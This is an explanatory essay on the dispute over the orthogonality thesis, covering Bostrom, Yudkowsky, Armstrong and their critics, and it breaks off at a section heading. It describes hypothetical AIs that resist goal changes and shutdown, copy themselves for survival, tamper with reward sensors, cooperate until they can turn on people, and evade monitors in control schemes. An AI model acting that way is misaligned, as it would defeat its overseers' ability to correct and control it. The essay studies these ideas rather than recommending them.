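# The dispute between MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and their critics over whether capable AI would have arbitrary goals

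## The two questions in dispute and how they arose

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because it is far more capable than any human, its plans work, and it eventually turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclips and the factories that make them. It kills people without malice, because they are in the way or their bodies contain usable atoms, and its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

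Hardly anyone expects a company to build this particular machine. The example illustrates what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. The term comes from geometry, where axes at right angles are orthogonal and a point's position along one doesn't determine its position along the other.

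People arguing about the thesis often conflate two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a highly capable AI could have a paperclip-like goal, meaning one that is worthless by human standards and that the AI pursues without regard for human interests. A single coherent example is enough to settle this. The second is how likely the AI that people actually build is to have such a goal, which depends on what engineers want, how they build their systems and what goes wrong.

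Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and the thesis's best-known defender besides Bostrom, draws this distinction himself in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki. He describes the thesis as a claim about which designs are possible, which leaves open whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip maker or a kind machine. He uses it to answer people who think that a sufficiently intelligent AI would turn out kind whatever its makers did. If even one possible design is both brilliant and indifferent to us, intelligence does not guarantee kindness, and a botched attempt at a kind AI will not automatically correct itself. The thesis does not establish how likely a botched attempt is, or whether the result would look anything like a paperclip maker.

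### The basic terms

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps it achieve a final goal. If a woman saves up for a violin because she loves to play, playing is her final goal and saving money is an instrumental one.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and we can then describe an agent as seeking the highest expected number, meaning the average weighted by probability. The paperclip maximizer has about the simplest utility function imaginable, the number of paperclips. A world with a thousand paperclips scores 1,000, and nothing else about that world affects the score, including whether anyone is alive in it. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of making a million paperclips, and otherwise none, has an expected score of 100,000, so the machine would choose it over a plan certain to make 50,000.

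Mind-design space is the set of all possible minds, and human minds are a small cluster within it. A chess grandmaster and a toddler are close together in this space because both think with a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and a thalamus, while an AI might be almost anywhere. The concept is meant to stop people from imagining an AI as a foreigner with odd customs and assuming that it must enjoy something.

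Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as survival and resources. An AI trying to prove a hard mathematical conjecture and an AI making paperclips would both have a use for more computers.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this idea in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a system will have unless its designers specifically counteract it, not a hunger or urge. Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would by default try to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their utility functions as they are. The reasoning is similar for each drive. Whatever the final goal, a system that no longer exists cannot advance it, and a system with more energy and materials can usually advance it further. A system might protect itself by placing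 copies of itself in distant locations, so that it could lose one and carry on.

Goal preservation, the drive to keep one's goals, is the least obvious of these, and Yudkowsky explains it with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he foresees that he would then commit murders, and he now thinks murder is bad. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would refuse a change to its code that would make it care about human welfare, because it would foresee fewer paperclips.

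Instrumental convergence explains why a bad final goal would be so dangerous, since even an AI with a very dull aim would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It doesn't explain which final goal a system will have in the first place. Omohundro's "unless" also shows that he was describing defaults. He described them for systems that behave like consistent maximizers of a utility function, an assumption that critics later attacked directly.

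### The two institutes and their critics

Two small organisations did most to defend the thesis. Yudkowsky co-founded one of them in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It is now based in Berkeley and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. For years its staff mainly did mathematical research on how to give a very capable AI a safe goal and ensure that it kept that goal. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, became its director in 2015 and is Yudkowsky's closest collaborator. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. They want governments to agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

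Bostrom founded the other, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers, who included Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord, studied risks to the whole of humanity. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after several years of friction with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020.

The two groups were separate institutions but belonged to the same intellectual circle. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a handbook chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and Bostrom co-edited the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which Yudkowsky published an early statement of his case about AI. FHI also sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he started the forum LessWrong in 2009. The same argument in papers from Oxford and from Berkeley therefore does not amount to two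 independent findings.

Some of their critics came from inside that circle. The economist Robin Hanson was a research associate at FHI and Yudkowsky's fellow blogger. In late 2008 the two argued at length over whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, and MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013. They mostly disagreed about speed and concentration of power, but their debate bears on the practical question because an AI with a strange goal does less damage if many others can hold it in check.

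Another group consisted of people trying to build general AI, the most persistent of whom was Ben Goertzel. Philosophers joined in after 2012. Several of them were moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants or believes, and some thought that a truly intelligent agent would recognize those facts and act on them. Machine learning researchers joined later still, and they ask how training shapes whatever goals a neural network ends up with.

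An early exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard illustrates how the two sides argue about different questions. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training AI systems to recognise human happiness, for instance in smiles and voices, and to value it. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling faces might count a tiny picture of a smiley as a smile, and that a superintelligence built around it might then fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* accuses him of confusing reinforcement learning, the general method of shaping behaviour through rewards, with one specific kind of neural network. It also points out that reinforcement learning already separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, just as Yudkowsky does. Hibbard therefore accepted the idea behind the orthogonality thesis, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about what a real system,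 trained in a particular way, would value.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

As a young man, Yudkowsky was sure that a superintelligence would be moral, and he wanted to build one as soon as possible. His autobiographical posts from September 2008 show that the thesis was a reaction against this belief (Yudkowsky, 2008).

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs his 1997 argument for building a superintelligence. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do, and one may act as though life has a meaning. Since humans have failed for millennia to agree on what that meaning is, the sensible course is to build a superintelligence and let it find out. His answer to anyone who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity was that if extinction is the right thing, the machine would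 be right to bring it about, and if nothing is right or wrong, building the machine is no worse than anything else.

He later found many flaws in this argument. One is that the step about zero treats utility as a substance that a meaningless world lacks. But the specific number doesn't affect which action is better. Suppose that life has a meaning with probability *p*, and that otherwise every outcome has the same utility *c*. Action A is then worth *p* × *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) × *c*, where *u*(A) is its utility if life has a meaning, and action B is worth *p* × *u*(B) + (1 − *p*) × *c*. The last term is the same in both sums, so it cancels whether *c* is 0 or 100. It cancels because all outcomes in that case are equally good, and they could all be equally wonderful.

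Correcting the other flaw leads to the orthogonality thesis. He had thought of "should" as a force that binds any mind that works out what it should do, so he had assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind to act is what humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, there is no reason to expect a machine to do what is right just because it is clever enough to know what people call right.

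Yudkowsky's *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) adds a further difficulty. By 1999 he believed that he knew nothing about morality, and that a superintelligence built without values would reason its way to the answer. He later asked where such a machine would get its method of moral reasoning. Thinking means running some specific computation, and a programmer who has no idea what morality is has no basis for choosing one computation over another, or for choosing a program that would write the right one. The programmer therefore has to supply some starting point. This is a good argument against values that appear from nowhere, but it does not show that the starting point must be hard to supply. A commenter on the post asked whether an AI might learn morality as a child does, and a version of that question is still central to the dispute.

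The change took years. According to LessWrong's summaries of two more of the 2008 posts, it started when he noticed a small inconsistency in his position (*That Tiny Note of Discord*) and continued when he let himself consider "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are good for people, as a contingency plan (*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*). He still did not slow down. He writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that it was late 2002 before he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He stopped planning to write code and admitted that he did not know how to build such an AI safely.

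This is a memoir, and Yudkowsky warns that he does not trust his own reconstruction of his old reasoning. His change of mind is not evidence for the thesis, but it helps explain his impatience with people who expect intelligence to bring good values with it, since he once held that view and thinks it could have killed everyone. He replaced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the proposal that, roughly, an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

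### Where the paperclips came from

The earliest known reference to a paperclip machine dates from a few months after that change of mind. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned one in passing in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He believes he wrote an earlier and fuller version, and in 2023 he offered $200 to whoever could find it.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) was the first published paper to use the example. Bostrom presented the example at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened at the end of July that year. Scholars usually submit conference papers months ahead, so the dates do not show who thought of it first. An older version of the wiki article *Paperclip Maximizer*, on GreaterWrong, credits Bostrom, while the current version on LessWrong credits Yudkowsky's mailing-list message.

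Both questions already appear in Bostrom's short paper. He first addresses possibility, saying that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or it might have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change it. A few pages later he briefly suggests how this could happen in practice, saying that a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system. He does not estimate how likely that is. He still thought the overall risk would be lowest if people developed superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

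The paper also contains an early form of the argument for goal preservation, which Bostrom offers as reassurance. An agent whose top goal is X will not turn itself into one that wants Y, because it would expect that change to lead to less of X, so an AI that starts out friendly will stay friendly. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal of making paperclips. Bostrom limits the argument to an AI with a definite, explicitly stated top goal. He doubts that it applies to humans, whose competing drives may not add up to a top goal, and he takes this as a reason to build AI with an explicit one. Developers of today's language models do not write in such a goal but train the models on huge amounts of text and then on feedback, so it is unclear how far Bostrom's condition holds for them.

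MIRI's circle has since changed what the example is supposed to teach. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly Paperclip Maximizer)* explains the new name in a historical note. Many readers had taken the story to be about an AI that was told to make paperclips and obeyed too well. Specialists call that an outer alignment failure, in which people give the system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky later said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the system some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that nobody chose and that looks random from outside. In this version, the paperclips are microscopic squiggles that happen to satisfy the AI's accidental goal using the least matter.

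It is hard to check whether he meant this all along. The message of March 2003 mentions a machine devoted to paperclips but does not dwell on how it got that goal, and Bostrom plainly attributed the mistake to the programmers' design. The renamed page still includes examples of the older kind, such as an AI that vaporises every human being to eliminate cancer, or one that reshapes all human faces into smiles because its designers used smiles as a measure of happiness.

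The difference matters a good deal for the critics. If the danger is badly worded instructions, then a machine built to understand what its makers meant and act on it would seem to solve much of the problem. But if the danger is a goal that nobody chose, understanding the instructions does not help, because the machine has no reason to follow them. The practical question then becomes what goals training gives a system.

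## The case that any goal is possible: Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, 2012 to 2015

The paperclip story had circulated for nine years before Bostrom named the idea behind it the orthogonality thesis and gave it a standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a short paper in *Minds and Machines*. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at FHI, published a longer defence the following year, and Yudkowsky then wrote a stronger version. All three wanted to answer people who expect a clever enough machine to work out what is right and do it.

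### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom starts with the space of possible minds, in which even people as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close together. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or offspring. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

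This helps to loosen intuitions, but a large space does not have to contain everything we can describe. Yudkowsky later quantified the argument. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that none of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be false. He admits that a sceptic could run the same argument for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A reader of his entry compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers, when mathematicians can prove that none does. So the size of the space gives a reason to doubt the claim that "no mind could want that", but it can't rule out an undiscovered theorem that restricts the goals of intelligent minds.

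Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, the capacity for instrumental reasoning: skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He says this holds "more or less" and mentions a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory for a complex goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, which also takes some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

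The 18th-century philosopher David Hume argued that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. On his view, someone who believes that giving to the poor is good still needs a desire before they will give anything. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. That would answer the obvious objection that a very intelligent agent would come to know what is good and be moved to act by that knowledge.

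Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom offers three ways the thesis could still be true. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it, so an excellent planner could lack them. Or people might be able to build a powerful optimizing system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still give it any goal they liked.

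John Danaher, a philosopher whose doctorate was on the foundations of ethics, found Bostrom's argument unconvincing. In a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), he reconstructed it with two premises. The first is that if two properties are orthogonal, one can vary without the other. The second is that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal. It follows that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion depends on the second premise, which Bostrom defended against objections but did not argue for directly.

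Danaher finds the defences weak too. If moral beliefs motivate, he expects them to motivate very strongly, because a moral belief is supposed to give someone a decisive reason to act. He also thinks skill at means-end reasoning must include the ability to form accurate beliefs. He points out that the alien optimizer defence merely restates the thesis, since Bostrom assumes the optimizer's builders could give it any goal.

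He is right about the alien optimizer. His point about accurate beliefs is weaker, because an engineer who needs the truth about steel may not need the truth about ethics to build a factory. Danaher more or less grants this in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), where he returned to the argument after Bostrom had repeated it in his book *Superintelligence*. He says it is harder to defeat the claim that intelligence may not bring true beliefs "in the domains we might like". He still leans towards the view that some moral beliefs motivate, but he is unsure, and with so much at stake he thinks people should proceed "as if" the thesis were true. Someone who thinks the thesis is probably false could accept that advice as a precaution.

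### A man who ignores future Tuesdays

Some philosophers hold that certain preferences are irrational no matter how well an agent plans. Bostrom discusses an example from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man cares normally about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does, but when he plans ahead, he always chooses agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day.

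Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument only requires the man to be intelligent in the instrumental sense, and he could be excellent at comparing surgeons and booking the most painful operation for the right day. Bostrom gives the same answer about morality. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and obey, an agent might plan flawlessly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

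Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". He thinks that if Parfit's example works, it is because people who are very good at prediction and planning could not keep up such an attitude towards their own future selves. The skills that Bostrom counts as intelligence would then rule the preference out. Danaher doesn't claim to know whether this is so, and he suspects nobody will know whether an AI could have the attitude until someone builds one.

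A narrow definition of intelligence makes sense here because people worried about AI want to know what a system will do. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that surround a star to collect its energy. The agent would be just as powerful if philosophers refused to call it intelligent because its aims are unreasonable. But a definition can't settle Danaher's question of whether great skill at planning would interfere with having some goals.

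Planning ability might rule out the preferences of the man in Parfit's example, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. On Monday he would pay to move a pain to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to move it away again, so a good planner in his position would keep working against himself. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have this problem, because it ranks outcomes the same way every day. So the example may show that planning ability rules out some preferences, but not that it rules out the goal of maximizing paperclips.

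Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon later raised a different objection to the narrow definition. They argue that the thesis depends on intelligence in the instrumental sense, while the claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control depends on general intelligence. If so, the two claims cannot both be premises in the same argument for an existential risk.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

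Bostrom calls goal preservation, which the story about Gandhi's pill illustrates, "goal-content integrity". He applies the term only to final goals, since a sensible agent revises its instrumental goals whenever it learns something useful. He thinks keeping its final goal may matter even more to a software agent than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little if someone deletes one copy while another with the same goal keeps running.

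He lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- **Social signalling.** Other agents might refuse to make a deal with an agent they cannot trust. It could then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them check that it has done so.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, which can give it a reason to please them or to frustrate them.
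- **Preferences about its own goals.** It might have the final goal of becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
- **Storage costs.** Part of its utility function might take up a lot of memory and cover situations that will almost never arise, so it would do better to delete that part.

Humans change their goals more readily than this. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child and expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even though they may not especially like children now.

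An agent can also have a reason to keep its goal without knowing how to keep it. If it redesigns itself, it has to predict what a more capable successor will do. MIRI's researchers worked on this problem for years by studying "tiling agents", which build successors with the same goal. Yudkowsky reports that by early 2017 they could describe an agent that reasons about itself and keeps its goal, but its computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements it considered. If a statement of size *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, size 5 takes about four billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion. Yudkowsky finds it encouraging that all these designs leave the choice of goal open. The work counts against the idea that self-reflection must lead to one particular goal, but it is weak evidence about machines that anyone could run.

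### What Bostrom said about building such a machine

Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility in a footnote. He writes that almost any combination of intelligence and goal could exist, but this doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans, even if we already knew how to build the intelligent part.

Bostrom also makes an engineering claim in the main text, that it would be easier to create an AI that counts sand or makes paperclips than one with human-like values. He repeats in his conclusion that a machine devoted to the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build. He does not argue for this claim, and it doesn't follow from orthogonality, though it sounds plausible because a programmer can specify pi in a few lines and nobody can do the same for human values. Goertzel rejected it. Even if such a machine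 would be easier to build, people often build difficult things because they want them.

Bostrom also describes three ways of predicting what a superintelligence would do. If its designers are competent, we can ask what goal they wanted it to have. If it began as a scan of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If we don't know its goal, we can ask what would be useful for almost any goal. He spends the rest of the paper on this last method, instrumental convergence, so he says little about which goals designers would choose or how often they would fail to instill them.

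Two of his examples there involve harmless-looking goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its count, because each new test makes it slightly more certain. It would continue as long as the tests had no drawback and there was nothing else it preferred to do. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for years, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

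### Armstrong's three stages

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong gives the direct argument that Danaher had found missing. He cites Danaher's post among the online criticism that made the thesis worth defending. He sets aside the literature on moral realism, because no experiment can currently settle that question, and asks what motivations people could put into a machine. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to refuse to detonate because people will die, and Armstrong asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

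Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient cannot remain highly efficient, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. Within those limits, he defends the claim that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". For AI that humans might build, he says his arguments fall short of proof and makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals.

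Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but the definition works for any reward signal, so AIXI would pursue any goal if we could measure progress towards it and use that measurement as the reward.

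A commenter on the 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence* spotted a gap in this argument. Armstrong had written that AIXI works with any utility function. The commenter replied that AIXI can only maximize a reward that arrives through its senses, and that making it care about the world itself would require major changes. In the published paper, Armstrong writes about measurable goals and reward signals, and in a footnote he sets aside the problem of how to measure a goal. If a camera counts paperclips and sends AIXI a reward for each one, AIXI might earn more reward by tampering with the camera than by making paperclips. AIXI is therefore a better example of an agent with an arbitrary reward than of an agent that wants paperclips.

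Armstrong then asks whether such an agent could exist in our universe, with a limited amount of computing power. He imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent some goal G and telling it to design a real machine that would achieve G. If it could succeed, a machine with that goal can exist, even though its designer cannot. Someone who denies the thesis will question the "if", but Armstrong uses the example to show how much they would have to deny. They must say that there is some goal G for which all of the following hold:

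- No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G.
- A designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to produce one.
- A human society would fail too, even if it wanted badly to succeed and had a million years.
- No course of reinforcement learning and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G.
- A rich and highly motivated human society could not pursue G successfully itself.

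The last item is the hardest to accept when G is making paperclips, but people already run paperclip factories and would run many more with enough incentive. This is about as strong as an argument for an existence claim can be without an actual example. Because a single successful method, however unusual, would make the claim true, the argument doesn't show whether any particular method of building AI would produce such a goal.

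In the second stage, Armstrong assumes that people can build human-level AI and asks which goals they could give it. If the program contains an explicit utility function, they can replace that function with another, so the thesis is trivially true for that design. He doesn't rely on this case, because neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no separate utility function to replace.

He looks instead at the goals people already have, such as those of saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If engineers could copy a human brain in software, they could make an AI with any goal some human has had. They might push the goal further by rewarding more extreme versions of it. They might even take the mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives far away and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is more speculative.

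Armstrong also tries to turn instrumental goals into final ones. With a gun to their head, many people would do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. In the same way, he combines a human-level planner that wants above all to survive with a simple monitor that erases the planner if it stops making progress towards G. The combined system behaves as if it wanted G. The obvious weakness is that a planner much cleverer than the monitor might find a way to switch it off. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike planner would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors, but this may not apply to minds less like ours.

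These examples describe things a team might do, so they are relevant to what people could build. They all depend on technology that Armstrong has to assume, and most involve someone trying to produce a strange goal.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AI. Humans would have to build a superintelligence through some process, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might not be able to reach every goal. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. "Incompleteness" means that large categories of goals are out of reach, and "convergence" means that every superintelligence humans design ends up with one of a few goals.

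Armstrong's main argument is against convergence. If designers want their machine to have goal G and have heard that superintelligences drift towards something else, they will use every trick they know to prevent it, and so will any earlier AIs that help them and share that goal. For convergence to be true, all of these efforts must fail every time. He also asks why design errors should lead to a narrow set of goals, when they seem more likely to produce a wide range of them. He grants that his argument is weaker against incompleteness.

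A commenter on the draft suggested a way that goals might still converge. An AI might need some kind of "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, and the same ability might lead it to decide that one goal is the right one. Armstrong replied that he wanted to show only that this was very unlikely, not impossible. The commenter thought even "very unlikely" was too strong, since the people we know who can improve their decision methods by philosophical reasoning also tend to question their goals, and nobody understands such reasoning well enough to say whether one comes with the other. Another commenter answered that an agent with a definite goal has no reason to drop it for being arbitrary, since dropping it would not help achieve it.

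### The oracle argument

Armstrong's best-known argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose we have an oracle and a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The human-level AI thinks of some actions, asks the oracle how many paperclips each would lead to, and takes the best one. Together they make up a superintelligent agent with the same goal. So anyone who says that such an agent is impossible must also say that nobody can build an oracle.

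Every superintelligence has to predict the results of its actions. Armstrong finds it very odd to suppose that this ability would work for one goal but disappear when someone tries to use it for another. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment on Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012). He thought anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis would have to believe that people can build a system that chooses between predicted outcomes by one special criterion but, mysteriously, not by any other.

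The computer engineer Wei Dai answered that the only practical ways to create a superintelligence might limit what goals it could have. It might have to evolve, for example, or start as a copy of a very intelligent human that then modifies itself. Attempts to build oracles and general planners might fail until a superintelligence already existed. Dai's objection weakens the oracle argument as a claim about what people could build first, but not as a claim about what could exist.

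Armstrong offers other methods for anyone who doubts oracles. A large committee of human-level AIs could supervise a superintelligence and make it work towards G. Or its controllers could promise a kind AI a great reward for working towards G for one day, turn it off that evening, and do the same with a new copy the next morning. He argues that his opponents must believe that all such methods fail, and that no trick anyone could think of would control a superintelligent AI.

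This is less of a problem for the opponents than Armstrong suggests. It isn't absurd to think that a superintelligence would always outwit its supervisors, and many people who worry about AI think it would. He concedes that the committee would fail against an AI that is "fantastically superhuman".

### Yudkowsky's strong form

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In the weak form, at least one possible agent pursues paperclips. That agent might still need a defect to keep pursuing them, such as an inability to notice that paperclips are pointless, and the defect might make it worse at other things. In the strong form, the agent needs no such defect and can be no more complicated, inefficient or twisted than the task of making paperclips already requires.

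He illustrates this with rich aliens who offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. We would build mines and factories, do research that might be useful later, and grow food for the workers. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at this as we would be if we were doing it for the money.

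We can write such an agent as a rule for choosing a policy, meaning a general plan of action. Let π be a policy, *o* a possible outcome, *P*(*o* | π) the probability of that outcome if the agent follows the policy, and *U*(*o*) the number that its utility function assigns to the outcome. The expected utility of the policy is

E[*U* | π] = Σ *P*(*o* | π) × *U*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*,

and the agent chooses the policy π for which this is highest.

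Suppose an AI runs a steelworks and can make either wire or girders. If it makes wire, there is a 90% chance of a million paperclips and a 10% chance of nothing. If it makes girders, there is an 80% chance of five bridges and a 20% chance of nothing. If its utility function *U* is the number of paperclips, wire has an expected utility of 900,000 and girders have 0, so it makes wire. If *U* is the number of bridges, wire has 0 and girders have 4, so it makes girders. The probabilities, the available policies and the rule for choosing between them are the same in both cases, so the AI's choice differs only because *U* does.

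Yudkowsky thinks it is misleading to say that a paperclip maximizer disagrees with us about morality. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, and an agent can answer it without any view about what is good. The maximizer works out which plan leads to the most paperclips and never considers whether it ought to follow that plan. Its behaviour would not be evidence that paperclips are as good as people, or that morality is a matter of taste.

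The distinction between facts and preferences also gives him a better answer to the sceptic who asks about minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. An agent with false beliefs about arithmetic will make mistakes when it builds things, and one that thinks the sky is green has a reason to check with a camera and correct itself. An agent that prefers paperclips makes no such mistake, and nothing it sees through the camera would show that it should prefer something else.

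The formula makes all this look easier than it is, because no real agent can consider every policy or know all the probabilities. A real agent has to decide what to investigate, and that decision depends partly on its goal. Yudkowsky relies on instrumental convergence here, arguing that a paperclip maximizer without any curiosity would still study electromagnetism if it expected the knowledge to help with paperclips later. The formula also treats *U* as a separate part that someone can replace, but nobody can find a line in a trained neural network that specifies its goal. The steelworks example shows that an agent of this form could have either goal, but leaves open whether people would ever build one.

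The strong form of the thesis allows for some goals being harder than others. Even for a huge payment, we could not make the number of apples on a table odd and even at the same time. An agent with that goal would fail, and Yudkowsky does not count this against the thesis. He would count it against the thesis if every goal except kindness to all sentient life were specially difficult for an agent to keep. He wants the thesis to be true in practice rather than by definition.

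The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky was much too confident. In comments on Yudkowsky's entry, first published on the explanatory website Arbital, he called 99% confidence in the strong reading "clearly crazy", because arguments about agents with unlimited computing power have no bearing on efficiency. He described several ways that reading could fail. Systems whose only goal is to spread their own influence might have an advantage, because they would not have to spend effort keeping their internal processes tied to some other goal. Useful learning methods might naturally aim at sensory signals, and redirecting them towards the outside world might always make them less efficient. And a large system might have to represent its goal in many places at once, so complex goals would take more resources than simple ones.

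Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano considered a race between two projects whose productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction. He estimated that a project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time, which he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

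Christiano also pointed out that most of these ways the thesis could fail would be bad news. If some goals are hard to build into an efficient agent, they are more likely to be the complicated things humans care about than paperclips. On his view, the thesis might be false in a way that makes a kind superintelligence harder to build, even though people sometimes hope it is false because they think a superintelligence would then have to be kind.

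### From possible goals to likely ones

Wei Dai had also asked Armstrong and Yudkowsky whom they were arguing against. If they meant only that arbitrary goals are possible in theory, Dai asked, did any AI researcher deny it, even for a builder with unlimited intelligence and computing power? Armstrong's paper does name some opponents whose claims can be answered by showing that a counterexample can exist: András Kornai, who had defended the idea that every rational agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others, and Mark Waser, who had argued that AIs which meet certain mild conditions would tend towards particular moral systems.

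In a short section on AI designers, Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis is much less useful to someone building a machine. The first AIs will come from a specific team with its own aims and methods, and its training methods will probably focus on a narrow part of the space of goals. For these designers, the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals, and that they have to work carefully to put them in.

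The name of the thesis has added to the confusion. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many people take "orthogonal" in its statistical sense of "uncorrelated" and so read the thesis as a claim about how often intelligence and good goals will occur together, which would make safe AI look extremely unlikely. Bostrom's thesis makes no such claim. A reader of Yudkowsky's entry similarly suspected that the thesis's defenders argue for a version that is true but useless, then use one that is useful but implausible.

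In a section of his draft that he left out of the published paper, Armstrong tried more directly to connect the thesis with what we should expect of AI. He called this version the "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis", after the branch of statistics that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew in 2012, if people could build superintelligent AI at all, they could build it with more or less any goal. This describes a lack of knowledge, and not knowing which goal an AI will have is no reason to treat all goals as equally likely.

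Armstrong expected the range of realistic goals to narrow as researchers learned which methods worked, what tasks people wanted AI to do and whether designers could give it the goals they intended. He thought the thesis in this form would "have pretty much collapsed" by the time the first AIs were about to be built. It would still be possible in theory to build an AI with any goal, but the AI would probably have either the goals its designers wanted or specific errors that people could by then describe.

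## Goertzel's objection that possible does not mean likely, 2010 to 2016

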